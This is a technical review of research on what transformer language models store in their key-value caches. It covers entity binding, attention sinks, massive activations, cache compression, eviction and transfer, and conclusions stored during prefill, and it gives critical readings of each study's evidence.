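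The experiments used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly (its accuracy on such stories was 95%). In one experiment, the correct answer was "coffee" in the target run and "tea" in the donor run, whose story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks. Patching the donor's residual vector at the last token into the target run after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. Patching it anywhere between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", which was the answer in neither run. This is hard to explain unless the vector contained a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the target story.

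In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues altered what the model had stored. They replaced the residual vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the vectors for the same words from a donor story, which contained the same two sentences in reverse order. This changed the recorded order of the words but not the words themselves, and the model's answer switched to the other drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. Unlike Feng and Steinhardt, they let the model recompute later tokens, so some of the effect may have passed through those tokens.

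The clearest evidence for a match between two copies comes from stories with a sentence stating that one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the answer for a character who had been watching. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the two patches worked only together, because patching one side alone leaves the address and the pointer mismatched.

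In this case, the model may fetch the ordering ID of the character being watched. Experiments that block attention to earlier sentences suggest this, but they use stories with only two characters, so they can't settle it. Prakash and colleagues found similar layer ranges on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, but call that evidence preliminary. Many smaller models can't do the task reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was correct in 72% of stories without visibility statements and 31% of those with them.

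### What happens with twenty pairs

With two pairs, a label only has to distinguish first from second. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used texts with up to 20 groups of entities and found that order alone was then unreliable. They call retrieval by order the positional mechanism. It is compatible with the position independence that Feng and Steinhardt reported, because the model can write a pair's place in the sequence into the residual vector during prefill, and rotating the key afterwards doesn't remove it.

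To distinguish the possible mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In their example, the target text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The donor text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. They patched the residual vector at the last token from the donor run into the target run, just before the layers where retrieval begins.

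| Mechanism | What the donor's vector would contain | Predicted answer in the target text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of Ann's pair, which is second | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism necessary. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim", but it processed "Tim" before "tea", so the entry at "Tim" can't contain "tea" as an address. The model must first get a pointer to "Tim" from a later token, then use it to find the name.

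An answer of "pie" could also mean that the patch had copied the finished answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donor answers that were missing from the target text, such as "cod". Patching at the same layer no longer produced the donor's answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer to an answer that the text didn't contain. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the model was not suppressing words missing from the text.

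In gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself for the first and last groups. For middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the indicated one, so the model still represented the position approximately. The lexical mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

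Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in one formula. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The score for group i is

Y_i = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1(i = i_L) + w_ref[i_R] · 1(i = i_R)

N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on i_P. The function 1(·) is one if its condition holds and zero otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights were fitted to gemma-2-2b-it's answers after patching. On held-out combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

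Comparing the full formula with the 0.44 reported for the positional mechanism alone exaggerates the full formula's advantage, because the 0.44 comes from a version that puts all the probability on one group. Even equal probabilities for all groups scored about 0.50. When the probability was spread in a bell curve, position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Removing the positional term from the full formula lowered its score to about 0.67, so position matters a good deal. The formula also predicts probabilities averaged over 150 interventions, which are easier to predict than individual answers.

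When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted neutral sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism became weaker. With 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional information for the first half of the groups had almost disappeared, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

These patches mostly changed the last token and not the cache, but they still bear on what the cache must contain, because a lexical lookup of Tim's drink can succeed only if the entry at "tea" contains something about "Tim". In Feng and Steinhardt's two-person test, such a stored name would have conflicted with the label after entries were exchanged, and the label evidently determined the answer. With 20 pairs, exchanging entries between prompts would probably work less well.

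### Several links in one vector

Adding a label to a word works as long as each word has its own entry. It fails if one vector has to represent a whole sentence. For "cats chase dogs", the sum cats + subject + dogs + object is the same as for "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models solve this by multiplication. Each word (the filler, f) has a vector, and so does each place in the structure (the role, r). The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of their components, and the whole structure becomes

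W (sum over all i of f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where W and b convert the table into a vector of the right size. As a simple case, let A be 1 and C be 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sequence CA then becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas plain addition would give the same result for both.

Their method, DISCOVER, fits such a formula to a model's residual vectors. McCoy and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. In every layer, they substituted the formula's output for the vectors at all input tokens that varied between prompts. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points with the best choice of roles, in which each token's vector represents that token and all earlier ones.

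They then edited parts of the original vectors by subtracting the formula's term for one filler and role and adding the term for another. For example, they could change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded in 97.8% of cases. They could also move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" from the tourists to the economists. When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective succeeded in 98.0% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. Across 31 types of edit with 100 cases each, the average success rate was 90.3%.

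McCoy and colleagues edited residual vectors, but the answers depended on the cache. The last token of the prompt predicts only a formatting marker. The answer comes after that marker, so the model can access the edited sentence only through stored keys and values.

Editing only the token in question worked almost as well as editing all affected tokens for replacing a word, but much less well for moving a word to another role. GPT-OSS-20b therefore stores a word's identity mostly in the word's own entry and spreads its place in the structure over many entries. In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, by contrast, editing only the countries was enough to exchange the answers. Those prompts used much simpler sentences, and the edits exchanged labels between two words with the same grammatical role.

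A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses exactly these roles. McCoy and colleagues defined the roles by hand for each task, and the method can succeed even if the model represents only some of the proposed information. To partly address this, they left some word-role combinations out of the fitting. The formula still performed well above a strict chance level on these in every task except arithmetic, so it hadn't merely memorised each pair.

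### Correct links and wrong answers

A model may correctly represent which attribute belongs to which entity and still answer incorrectly. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe recovered the correct attribute in 73% of the trials that GPT-OSS-20b got wrong. In *Legible Failures* (2026), pushing the internal state along the direction for the decoded attribute corrected 24.5 to 59.3% of failed trials in four Pythia models, compared with 7.3 to 13.6% for random directions of equal length.

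How well the repair works depends on the model and the type of link. Steering towards the known correct answer at the chosen place had a nearly complete effect in most models, but an effect of only 0.18 in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. When a later instruction changed an attribute, a probe on Pythia-1.4B's failed trials did little better than guessing among the attributes in the prompt (0.307), so it found little sign of a correct link that the model had failed to use.

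## Patterns that recur in every cache

The addresses and labels described so far depend on what the text says. Other features of a cache look much the same for any text, and researchers should know them to avoid misreading an experiment. For example, a striking attention pattern may have nothing to do with the task, and deleting an entry can break a model even if it contains no useful information.

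### Attention sinks

One such feature came to light when engineers tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B predict a book of 65,000 tokens with room for 1,024 entries in its cache. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache kept the latest 1,024 entries, but only 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. The first four entries matter because of their position, whatever the tokens are. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60.

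Llama-2-7B gave the first token a large share of attention in every head above the bottom two layers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that attention weights sum to one. Every later token can attend to the first, so the model most easily learns to put unneeded weight there.

The worked example from the first section shows how a sink lets a head do almost nothing. Two positions had scores of 1 and 0 and values of 8 and 2, and the output was 6.39. If we add a sink with a score of 6 and a value of 0, it takes 99.1% of the weight and the output falls to 0.06. The head can still respond to a strong match. If another query gives the first ordinary position a score of 9, that position gets 95% of the weight and the output is 7.62. Deleting the sink returns the output for the original query to 6.39. In a real model, deleting the sink would make many heads that had contributed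 almost nothing add large vectors to the residual stream, which probably explains the collapse.

The damage varies between models. Losing the initial tokens raised perplexity from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, but only from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B. Llama-2-7B needed about four initial tokens to recover fully. Xiao and colleagues suspected this was because its training samples did not all begin with the same token, and they trained small models to test this. A model with a dedicated, learnable first token needed only that one entry (perplexity 18.01), while an ordinary model scored 18.49 with one initial token and 18.05 with two. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

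They also trained a model whose softmax has an extra 1 in the denominator, which is equivalent to a permanent position with a key and value of zero. This model still depended on its initial tokens, and its perplexity rose to 29,214 without them. A likely reason is that a zero key scores zero against every query, so a head can put most of its attention there only by giving all other positions negative scores, whereas a learned key can get a high score itself.

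### Massive activations and small values

In 2026, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the unusual keys back to massive activations. These are components of a token's residual vector that exceed normal sizes by several orders of magnitude. They arise as follows:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention part of each layer applies a fixed linear map to it. In the early layers, this turns its residual vector towards a particular direction.
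2. A feed-forward layer amplifies that direction roughly quadratically and adds huge values to a few components. In Qwen3-8B this happens in layer 7 of 36.
3. Later layers add comparatively little to these components, so the huge values persist until the last layers cancel them.
4. Before each attention step, normalisation scales the whole vector to a fixed length. The huge components account for nearly all of that length, so everything else shrinks.

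Suppose a vector has 4,096 components, where two are 1,000 and 500 and the rest are about 1. Normalising the vector to a length of 64 changes these two to about 57 and 29, and the rest to about 0.06. Little information about the token remains, so the attention layer receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token is, and computes nearly the same key from it. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to other keys.

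In each of the seven models Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in a text, but rarely did so later. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in early layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer.

A constant key explains why a sink attracts attention, but the sink's value must also be small for the head to do almost nothing. Researchers call a token with high attention and an unusually small value a value-state drain, a term that *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reviews. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measures this in a robot-control model that processes images and text. In one layer, the start token received 78% of the attention, but its value had a length of 0.73, while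 the median was 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. Multiplying attention share by value length gives roughly 0.57 for the start token and 0.69 for the language tokens, which received 11% of the attention.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes the near-zero value to the first token's lack of meaning. This explanation fits poorly with the finding that almost any word in first position develops massive activations. The first token's normalised vector is nearly constant across prompts, so a value matrix only needs to map one direction close to zero to make the value small in every prompt.

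Sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but Sun and colleagues showed that neither requires the other. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and measured how common sinks were, using the sink ratio.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation of layer outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
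| A gate on each head that depends on the current residual vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 components in place of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

Changing the normalisation nearly eliminated massive activations but left the sinks. Leaving early positions out of the training loss made most sinks disappear, while the activations grew tenfold. Adding a gate that lets a head scale down its own output made sinks rare without raising perplexity, but a gate with a fixed setting left the sink ratio at 41.3%. The gate results support the view that a sink turns a head off when the context offers nothing useful to it.

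Other 2026 work disputes that all sinks do this. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast the same content to many positions. An attention map can't tell them apart, but the values can. If a head puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a sink, its output is no longer than δ, and no value is longer than V, then the length of the sink's value can be at most

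(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 90% of its attention weight on the sink, the longest value vector has length 10, and the head's output has length at most 0.1, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than 1.22. A sink with a much longer value vector must be adding something to the output.

Fesser and colleagues found both types in the image model DINOv2. In early and middle layers, many sinks had values less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Setting such a value to zero made little difference, but replacing it with an ordinary value was disruptive. In deeper layers, some sinks had values of normal length and added nearly the same vector everywhere. Removing that contribution changed the model's final representations.

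These results don't transfer directly to language models, because positions in DINOv2 can attend in both directions. Under a causal mask, the first token can't collect information from later text, so it can pass on only what it contains. Later punctuation can collect information from the text before it, and some of it does hold conclusions about that text. The causal mask also means that patching the first token's entry between two prompts has no effect if both begin with the same token, because the entries are identical.

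### Large key channels, low rank and rotation

In the key cache, the same few components, or channels, are large across many tokens, while values show no comparable pattern. KIVI, a compression method from 2024, relies on this difference. It rounds keys separately for each channel and values separately for each token, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) describe in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*.

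For example, the key (100, 1, −1, 0.5) might be stored with only four levels (two bits) per number. If one scale covers the whole key, the levels are about 34 apart, and the last three components all become −1. If each channel has its own scale, and the second channel ranges from −1 to 1 over the text, its levels are only 0.67 apart, which preserves differences within that channel. Comparing raw keys by distance raises a similar problem, because the large channels can hide differences in all the others.

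Keys and values also tend to lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than they have components. Methods such as PALU and Eigen Attention therefore discard the directions with the least energy. Laus and colleagues treat this as a special case of a classical rule for distributing bits. A direction with variance σ² gets

b = ½ log₂(σ²/λ) bits if σ² is greater than λ, and none otherwise

where the threshold λ depends on the total number of bits available. If λ is 1, a direction with variance 16 gets two bits, one with variance 4 gets one, and one with variance 0.5 gets nothing.

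However, a low-variance direction can matter to the output. Laus and colleagues point out that an error in a key has an effect only where it aligns with a query, that errors at tokens with little attention have little effect, and that the output matrix reshapes errors in values. They derived a measure that accounts for these effects and used it to distribute the bits. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, their method compressed the cache about 5.8 times with almost no loss of accuracy on five benchmarks, while KIVI, PALU and a third method each lost accuracy on at least one. Qasim and colleagues' finding that projections with 95% of the spectral energy still produced mostly different tokens also suggests that low-variance directions can matter.

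Rotary encoding complicates the geometry of keys further. Teng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow KV*, give the usual formula, in which pair number i of a key with d components turns by

θ_i = 10000^(−2i/d) radians per token, with i running from 0 to d/2 − 1

In a key with 128 components, the fastest-rotating pair of components completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Moving a word by a few positions therefore changes its stored key mainly in the fast pairs. Rotation preserves the length of each pair but can move magnitude from one component to the other. Researchers can undo the rotation exactly if they know the position, and should usually do so before training a probe on keys or averaging keys from different positions.

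### Predicting one model's cache from another's

Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, examined whether two models of different sizes store related information. They ran both on 500 texts of 1,024 tokens and removed the rotation from the keys. For each head of the target model, they then fitted a linear map from the source model's entries at the same token:

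K̂ = XW + b, with W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Here X contains the source's keys from selected layers, Y contains the target's true keys, and both are centred before fitting. The small constant λ stabilises the solution and is unrelated to the threshold above. Values have a separate map of the same form.

A single layer of Qwen3-14B's cache explained 56% of the variance in Qwen3-32B's keys and 32% of the variance in its values. Several layers together explained 79% and 65%. Some of the information the larger model stores in one layer is therefore spread over several layers of the smaller one.

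Heo and colleagues then had the target model answer from the mapped cache without processing the prompt. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage of what it achieves with its own cache. The average covers five benchmarks, including HellaSwag and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems that the model solves step by step.

| Source and target | Average | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
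| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 93.3% | 36.6% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 58.7% | 1.6% |

Heo and colleagues count the first four pairs as successes, with 73 to 98% of accuracy retained. These averages are inflated because guessing alone scores 25% or 50% on four of the five benchmarks. When they corrected for guessing, the Llama pair retained 63% and the two failing pairs retained 15% and 11%. The Llama pair also lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K, so a mapped cache can be good enough to choose a plausible story ending but still lack details needed for a calculation.

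A good linear fit did not guarantee a usable cache. The Llama maps explained 84% of the variance in keys and retained 94% of HellaSwag accuracy from the small model to the large one, but only 37% in the opposite direction. Across 12 pairings, the fit for keys had a correlation of −0.20 with HellaSwag retention. The similarity between the attention outputs from the mapped and true caches predicted retention better, with a correlation of 0.57. As with compression, the effect of an error depends on how sensitive the target's queries are to it.

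When Heo and colleagues replaced the linear map with a small neural network, HellaSwag retention rose from 68.0% to 92.3% for one failing pair and from 58.7% to 95.5% for the other, so the two failures don't show that the caches lacked common information. The relation between those caches is apparently nonlinear, or at least the linear maps didn't generalize beyond the texts they were fitted on.

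The successes suggest that models of one family organise much of their cache in a similar way, up to a linear change of coordinates. They don't show that the models compute the same intermediate results in corresponding heads, because each map draws on all heads of several layers, and the complete set of maps for a pair has 1.0 to 3.4 billion parameters. Both models processed the same tokens, so some of the fit must come from the tokens themselves. Repeating the test with a random-weight source model, as Ye and colleagues did for probes, would help separate this effect from what training adds. The two models in each of the six pairs came from the same family and had the same number and size of key-value heads, so whether the method works between families is an open question.

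### Deleting entries to see which ones matter

For a single head, the effect of deleting an entry follows from the attention formula. If position j has weight a and value v_j, and the head's output is o, deleting the position changes the output by

o′ − o = a/(1 − a) × (o − v_j)

Attention weight alone can't show how much deleting an entry will change the output. Deleting an entry with half of the weight changes nothing if its value equals the output. The sink in the example had a value of 0, only 0.058 away from the output, but deleting it changed the output by 6.33 because a/(1 − a) was about 108.

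In *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, Kim and Park (2026) multiply an attention-based importance score by the length of the value vector, because an entry's attention weight times its value determines what it adds to the residual stream. Sinks would score low on this measure, so they exempt them from deletion. They also argue that current attention captures only direct reads. Their method treats attention weights as links between tokens and uses PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to pass importance along these links. In layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting scores were better than current attention at predicting which tokens would receive attention later.

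Later entries keep whatever they drew from an earlier one during prefill, so a multi-step score does not preserve indirect influence. It can help only if it predicts which entries later tokens will read.

Many cache entries can be deleted with little effect on scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.35 with its full cache. With half of the entries deleted, it averaged 47.47 under Kim and Park's method and 43.69 under SnapKV, which keeps the entries that tokens at the end of the prompt attend to most. With 90% deleted, the averages were 36.88 and 33.23. SnapKV did better in Gemma-3-12B at 90%, so neither method is consistently better. Both methods deleted entries after the model had processed the whole prompt, so the results don't mean that half of the text was irrelevant.

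When a model reasons at length with a limited cache, it has to keep deleting entries as it writes. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) compares several deletion rules on eight reasoning benchmarks. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, when the cache can hold 128 or 512 entries.

| Entries kept | GSM8K, 128 | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, 128 | MATH-500, 512 |
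|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no limit) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Most attention from recent tokens (SnapKV, adapted to decoding) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Most accumulated attention, plus recent tokens (H2O) | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| First few and most recent tokens (StreamingLLM) | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Shortest keys (KNorm) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| High attention and little redundancy (R-KV) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

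Xiao and colleagues found that a model can still predict text fluently when its cache keeps only the sinks and the most recent tokens, but this isn't enough for reasoning. On ReClor, which asks logical questions about a passage, this method scored 0.06 even with 512 entries, compared with 0.51 for the full cache, probably because it discarded the passage.

The two best rules both select entries by attention, so attention is a useful but incomplete guide. Attention from recent tokens worked much better than attention accumulated over the whole text. But the adapted SnapKV scored about the same with 128 entries as with 512, so the limit may not have constrained it as tightly as it did the other rules. Each score also rests on two samples of 100 questions, so differences of a few points, including the apparent gain over the full cache, may be due to chance.

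In *KV-Rescue*, Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when a model keeps only part of its cache. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B generate eight candidates for each step of a MATH-500 solution, and a second model picked the best. Accuracy was 84.0% with the full cache. When they kept only the latest 128 tokens and a selection of other entries, accuracy was 69.2% with 128 selected entries and 52.8% with 64. Some solutions turned into strings of unrelated symbols, and others repeated a word until they reached the length limit. The average number of steps rose from 27 to 114.

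These conspicuous breakdowns account for only part of the drop in accuracy. At the smallest limit, accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong solutions with at least 256 steps rose by 11. Many wrong solutions must therefore have been shorter. In one example, the model lost track of which quantity it had to find.

Cheong and colleagues attribute much of the loss to missing information. When they let a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a full cache also propose steps, accuracy with 64 selected entries rose to 81.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model still contributed most of the steps, so it could continue the calculation when the smaller model supplied some based on the complete text.

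## Conclusions stored while the prompt is read

A long prompt can go out of date while a model is still using it. Suppose a customer-service model has read that an order is pending, and the order has since shipped. Recomputing the whole cache is slow, so an engineer might replace only the entries for the changed word. The model then still acts on the old value, as Bojie Li of Pine AI reported in *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (June 2026). Li explains that the model already worked out what to do while reading the prompt, and that the entries of later tokens contain this conclusion.

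### Four versions of one cache

The policy in Li's example lets the model cancel only pending orders, so the model should cancel if the status field contains "pending" and refuse if it contains "shipped". Li compares four states of the cache after the field changes from "pending" to "shipped".

| State of the cache | Entries at the status field | Entries after the field | Decision recovery, Llama-3.1-8B |
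|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old | 0 by definition |
| Field-only | new | old | −0.028 |
| Full-downstream | new | new | 1.0 |
| Oracle (the whole prompt processed again) | new | new | 1 by definition |

Decision recovery is the recovered fraction from the first section, with the stale cache as the target and the oracle as the donor. Recomputing the field and everything after it gives the same cache as processing the whole prompt again, so the recovery of 1.0 is expected. In the field-only state, the last token can read "shipped" directly from the new entries, but this has almost no effect on the decision.

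Many of the tests used a longer prompt of the same type, with about 958 tokens. The field is an account role, and the rule requires the model to escalate requests from suspended users instead of carrying them out. Thirty unrelated rules follow, then the customer's request and an instruction to choose the next action. The model therefore processes the request during prefill, so this experiment doesn't show that it prepares for questions that aren't in the prompt.

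### A conclusion or a copy

A simpler explanation for the field-only result is that later tokens might contain copies of the old status, and the last token might apply the rule to one of those copies. Li tested this by leaving the field unchanged and changing one word of the rule, the role that triggers escalation. When the user is a verified administrator, the model should escalate if the rule names verified administrators and carry out the request if it names suspended users instead.

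Li replaced all entries after the altered word with those from the opposite prompt. Recovery was between 0.998 and 1.009 in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing only the altered word's entry gave a recovery between −0.007 and 0.007. Since the field was identical in both prompts, a copy of the field can't explain the difference.

A copy of the altered rule word still could, if the last token compared that copy with the field. Li's probes make this unlikely. Let f be 1 if the user is an administrator and −1 if the user is suspended, and let t encode the role named in the rule the same way. The model should escalate when f = t. Both f and t average zero over the two cases that call for escalation, and also over the two that don't, so a linear probe given only separate copies of the two words would do no better than chance. Li's probe could still decode the conclusion from the residual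 vectors at later tokens, so the model had combined the two words there.

The model also uses some of what the probe finds. Li averaged the difference between the residual vectors for the two conclusions over prompts balanced in this way. Adding the resulting direction at a single token in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. Replacing the token's whole residual vector had about two and a half times as much effect.

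In another test, Li left the field intact and replaced the later entries with those for the opposite conclusion. The decision followed this "false note" almost completely (0.98 to 1.02). The test adds less than it seems to, because its cache is composed in nearly the same way as the field-only one. In both, the field indicates one action and all later entries come from a run in which the other was correct. The new finding is that replacing only the eight most influential positions flipped the decision in most cases.

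Li also estimated the layers at which the model writes and reads the conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could detect the conclusion at a later delimiter (a punctuation mark or line break) from about layer 10. At the last token, the logit lens settled on the final decision only at about layer 23. This order fits the account, but the size of the gap is uncertain because a trained probe would tend to detect a result earlier than the logit lens even at the same token.

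### Which positions hold the conclusion

To locate the conclusion, Li patched later positions one at a time and ranked them by effect. Patching the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in three models, and patching the top 16 recovered 0.86 to 0.92. Eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In a representative prompt, the top positions were punctuation at the end of the rule and tokens in the final instruction. Delimiters like these can also be attention sinks, but patching tests their content directly.

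A few attention heads at the last token read the conclusion. Patching the outputs of 12 such heads recovered 0.72 to 0.82 of the decision in four models, while patching random heads recovered about zero. The heads that write the conclusion are harder to isolate. Patching the best of them at a single delimiter recovered at most 0.28, probably because the model writes the conclusion at many positions.

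Li also found that a single sparse-autoencoder feature separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting that feature alone to the opposite value changed almost nothing. Setting the ten best features recovered 0.50, and setting 30 recovered 0.54.

### Results that fit less well

The abstract's claim that the field's own entries drive "under 1%" of the decision holds for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (0.005), but it doesn't generalise. Editing only the field's entries recovered 0.137 in Mistral-7B, and 0.25 to 0.63 when the model only had to look up an attribute, which requires no conclusion. In Llama-3.1-70B, with the field inside a stored user profile, the same edit recovered 0.55. Li counts the 70B result as a confirmation because recomputing 16 later tokens as well raised recovery to 0.84, but the field-only edit had already produced more than half of the effect.

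The conclusion is also less localised in some models. When Li repeated the tests with cancel-or-refuse decisions, eight random positions recovered 0.48 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.53 in Mistral-7B, while the top eight recovered about 0.95 in both. Both the models and the task differed from those in the earlier tests, so either could be the reason. In a further test on four models, Li exchanged all later entries except the selected ones. Li writes in the main text that this left the decision unchanged, but reports shifts of 0.18 to 0.32 in the appendix.

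In Qwen3-8B, the field-only edit recovered nothing when the model answered directly and everything (1.00) when it wrote out a chain of thought first. The reasoning comes after the edit, so the model can use the new status and apply the rule again. The stored conclusion therefore determines direct answers, but the model can still return to the facts when it reasons first. In one recorded example, it wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the edited cache, compared with 249 with a fresh one.

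Li's preferred repair is to leave the cache unchanged and append a line saying that the status has changed and that the new value overrides the old one. With this line, Qwen3-8B assigned the correct action a probability of 1.00 on eight tasks. Stating only the new value worked about as well. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate worked less well (0.81).

All of these findings come from one preprint, written by one author at one company, that also promotes a method for editing caches. Several of the mechanism tests used only 12 or 18 prompts built from templates. The code is public, but having other groups try to replicate the findings with different prompts would be a more useful check than rerunning it.

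### Repairing part of an edited cache

Mao, Mackey and Lin ran one such check in *Contiguity, Not Importance* (September 2026). They placed a short invented record in about 5,000 tokens of unrelated text. In one version, the record gives X the alias A, and a table below it lists the value 4471 for A and 8730 for B. The edit changes X's alias to B but not the table. They asked for X's value only after the model had filled the cache.

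Each repair recomputed the edited words plus 32 later positions, but the repairs used different rules to choose those positions. The score is again a recovered fraction, measured on the difference in log probability between the new answer and the old one.

| Later positions recomputed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 32 immediately after the edit | 0.993 | 1.007 | 0.937 |
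| The nearest delimiters | 0.126 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Those with most attention from the question | 0.533 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Those whose keys and values changed most in layer 2 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Random | 0.078 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Those with the largest effect when patched | 0.409 | 0.187 | 0.096 |

Every repair also refreshed the edited words, so the low scores for random positions support Li's central claim. The model had evidently used the alias while reading the table, before the question about X appeared. When the answer was the edited text itself, every rule recovered 0.98 to 1.00. This agrees with Li's finding that the field's own entries matter more for simple lookups, and the effect is stronger here.

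The conclusion apparently has no standard location. Recomputing the delimiters did almost nothing in two of the models, and Mao and colleagues found that most of the effect was in words and numbers. In this task, 61 to 71% of the positive patching effect was in the table, which contains the answer.

The last row of the table looks odd because its positions had the largest effect when patched. Patching just eight of them from a fresh cache recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the margin, but recomputing the same eight in the old cache recovered 0.01 to 0.21. A patched entry comes from a run in which all earlier entries were correct, whereas a recomputed entry depends on the old entries around it and so picks up the old alias again. Patching shows where correct information can change the answer, but it reveals little about which entries the model needs to rebuild that information. Li had already called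 repairing only a few positions unreliable, since four were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model but a 4-billion-parameter model needed more than 64.

Recomputing a continuous stretch works because each token can read the corrected entries just before it. In typical Llama and Qwen prompts, the distance from the edit to the end of the table was 24 to 30 tokens, which explains why recomputing 32 positions was enough and recomputing eight recovered at most 0.11. When Mao and colleagues moved the table at least 250 tokens further down, recomputing the 32 positions after the edit recovered only 0.01 to 0.09.

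They then recomputed a window at the table itself, whose location they knew. This recovered about 0.9 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.43 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 to 0.64 in Mistral-7B. Apparently, tokens in Qwen's table could get most of the necessary information directly from the edited alias, whereas the other two models relied more on tokens in between. The Llama figures cover only the questions it could answer with a fresh cache, about a third of them at this distance.

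Li obtained a related result by processing parts of a prompt separately and joining their caches. One line said which setting governed a request, and another gave that setting's value. On 80 decisions, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with an ordinary run 76% of the time when both lines were in the same part and 46% when they were in different parts. When the lines were in different parts, the second line's tokens had never attended to the first, so they couldn't contain the link between the two.

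### Hiding an old record

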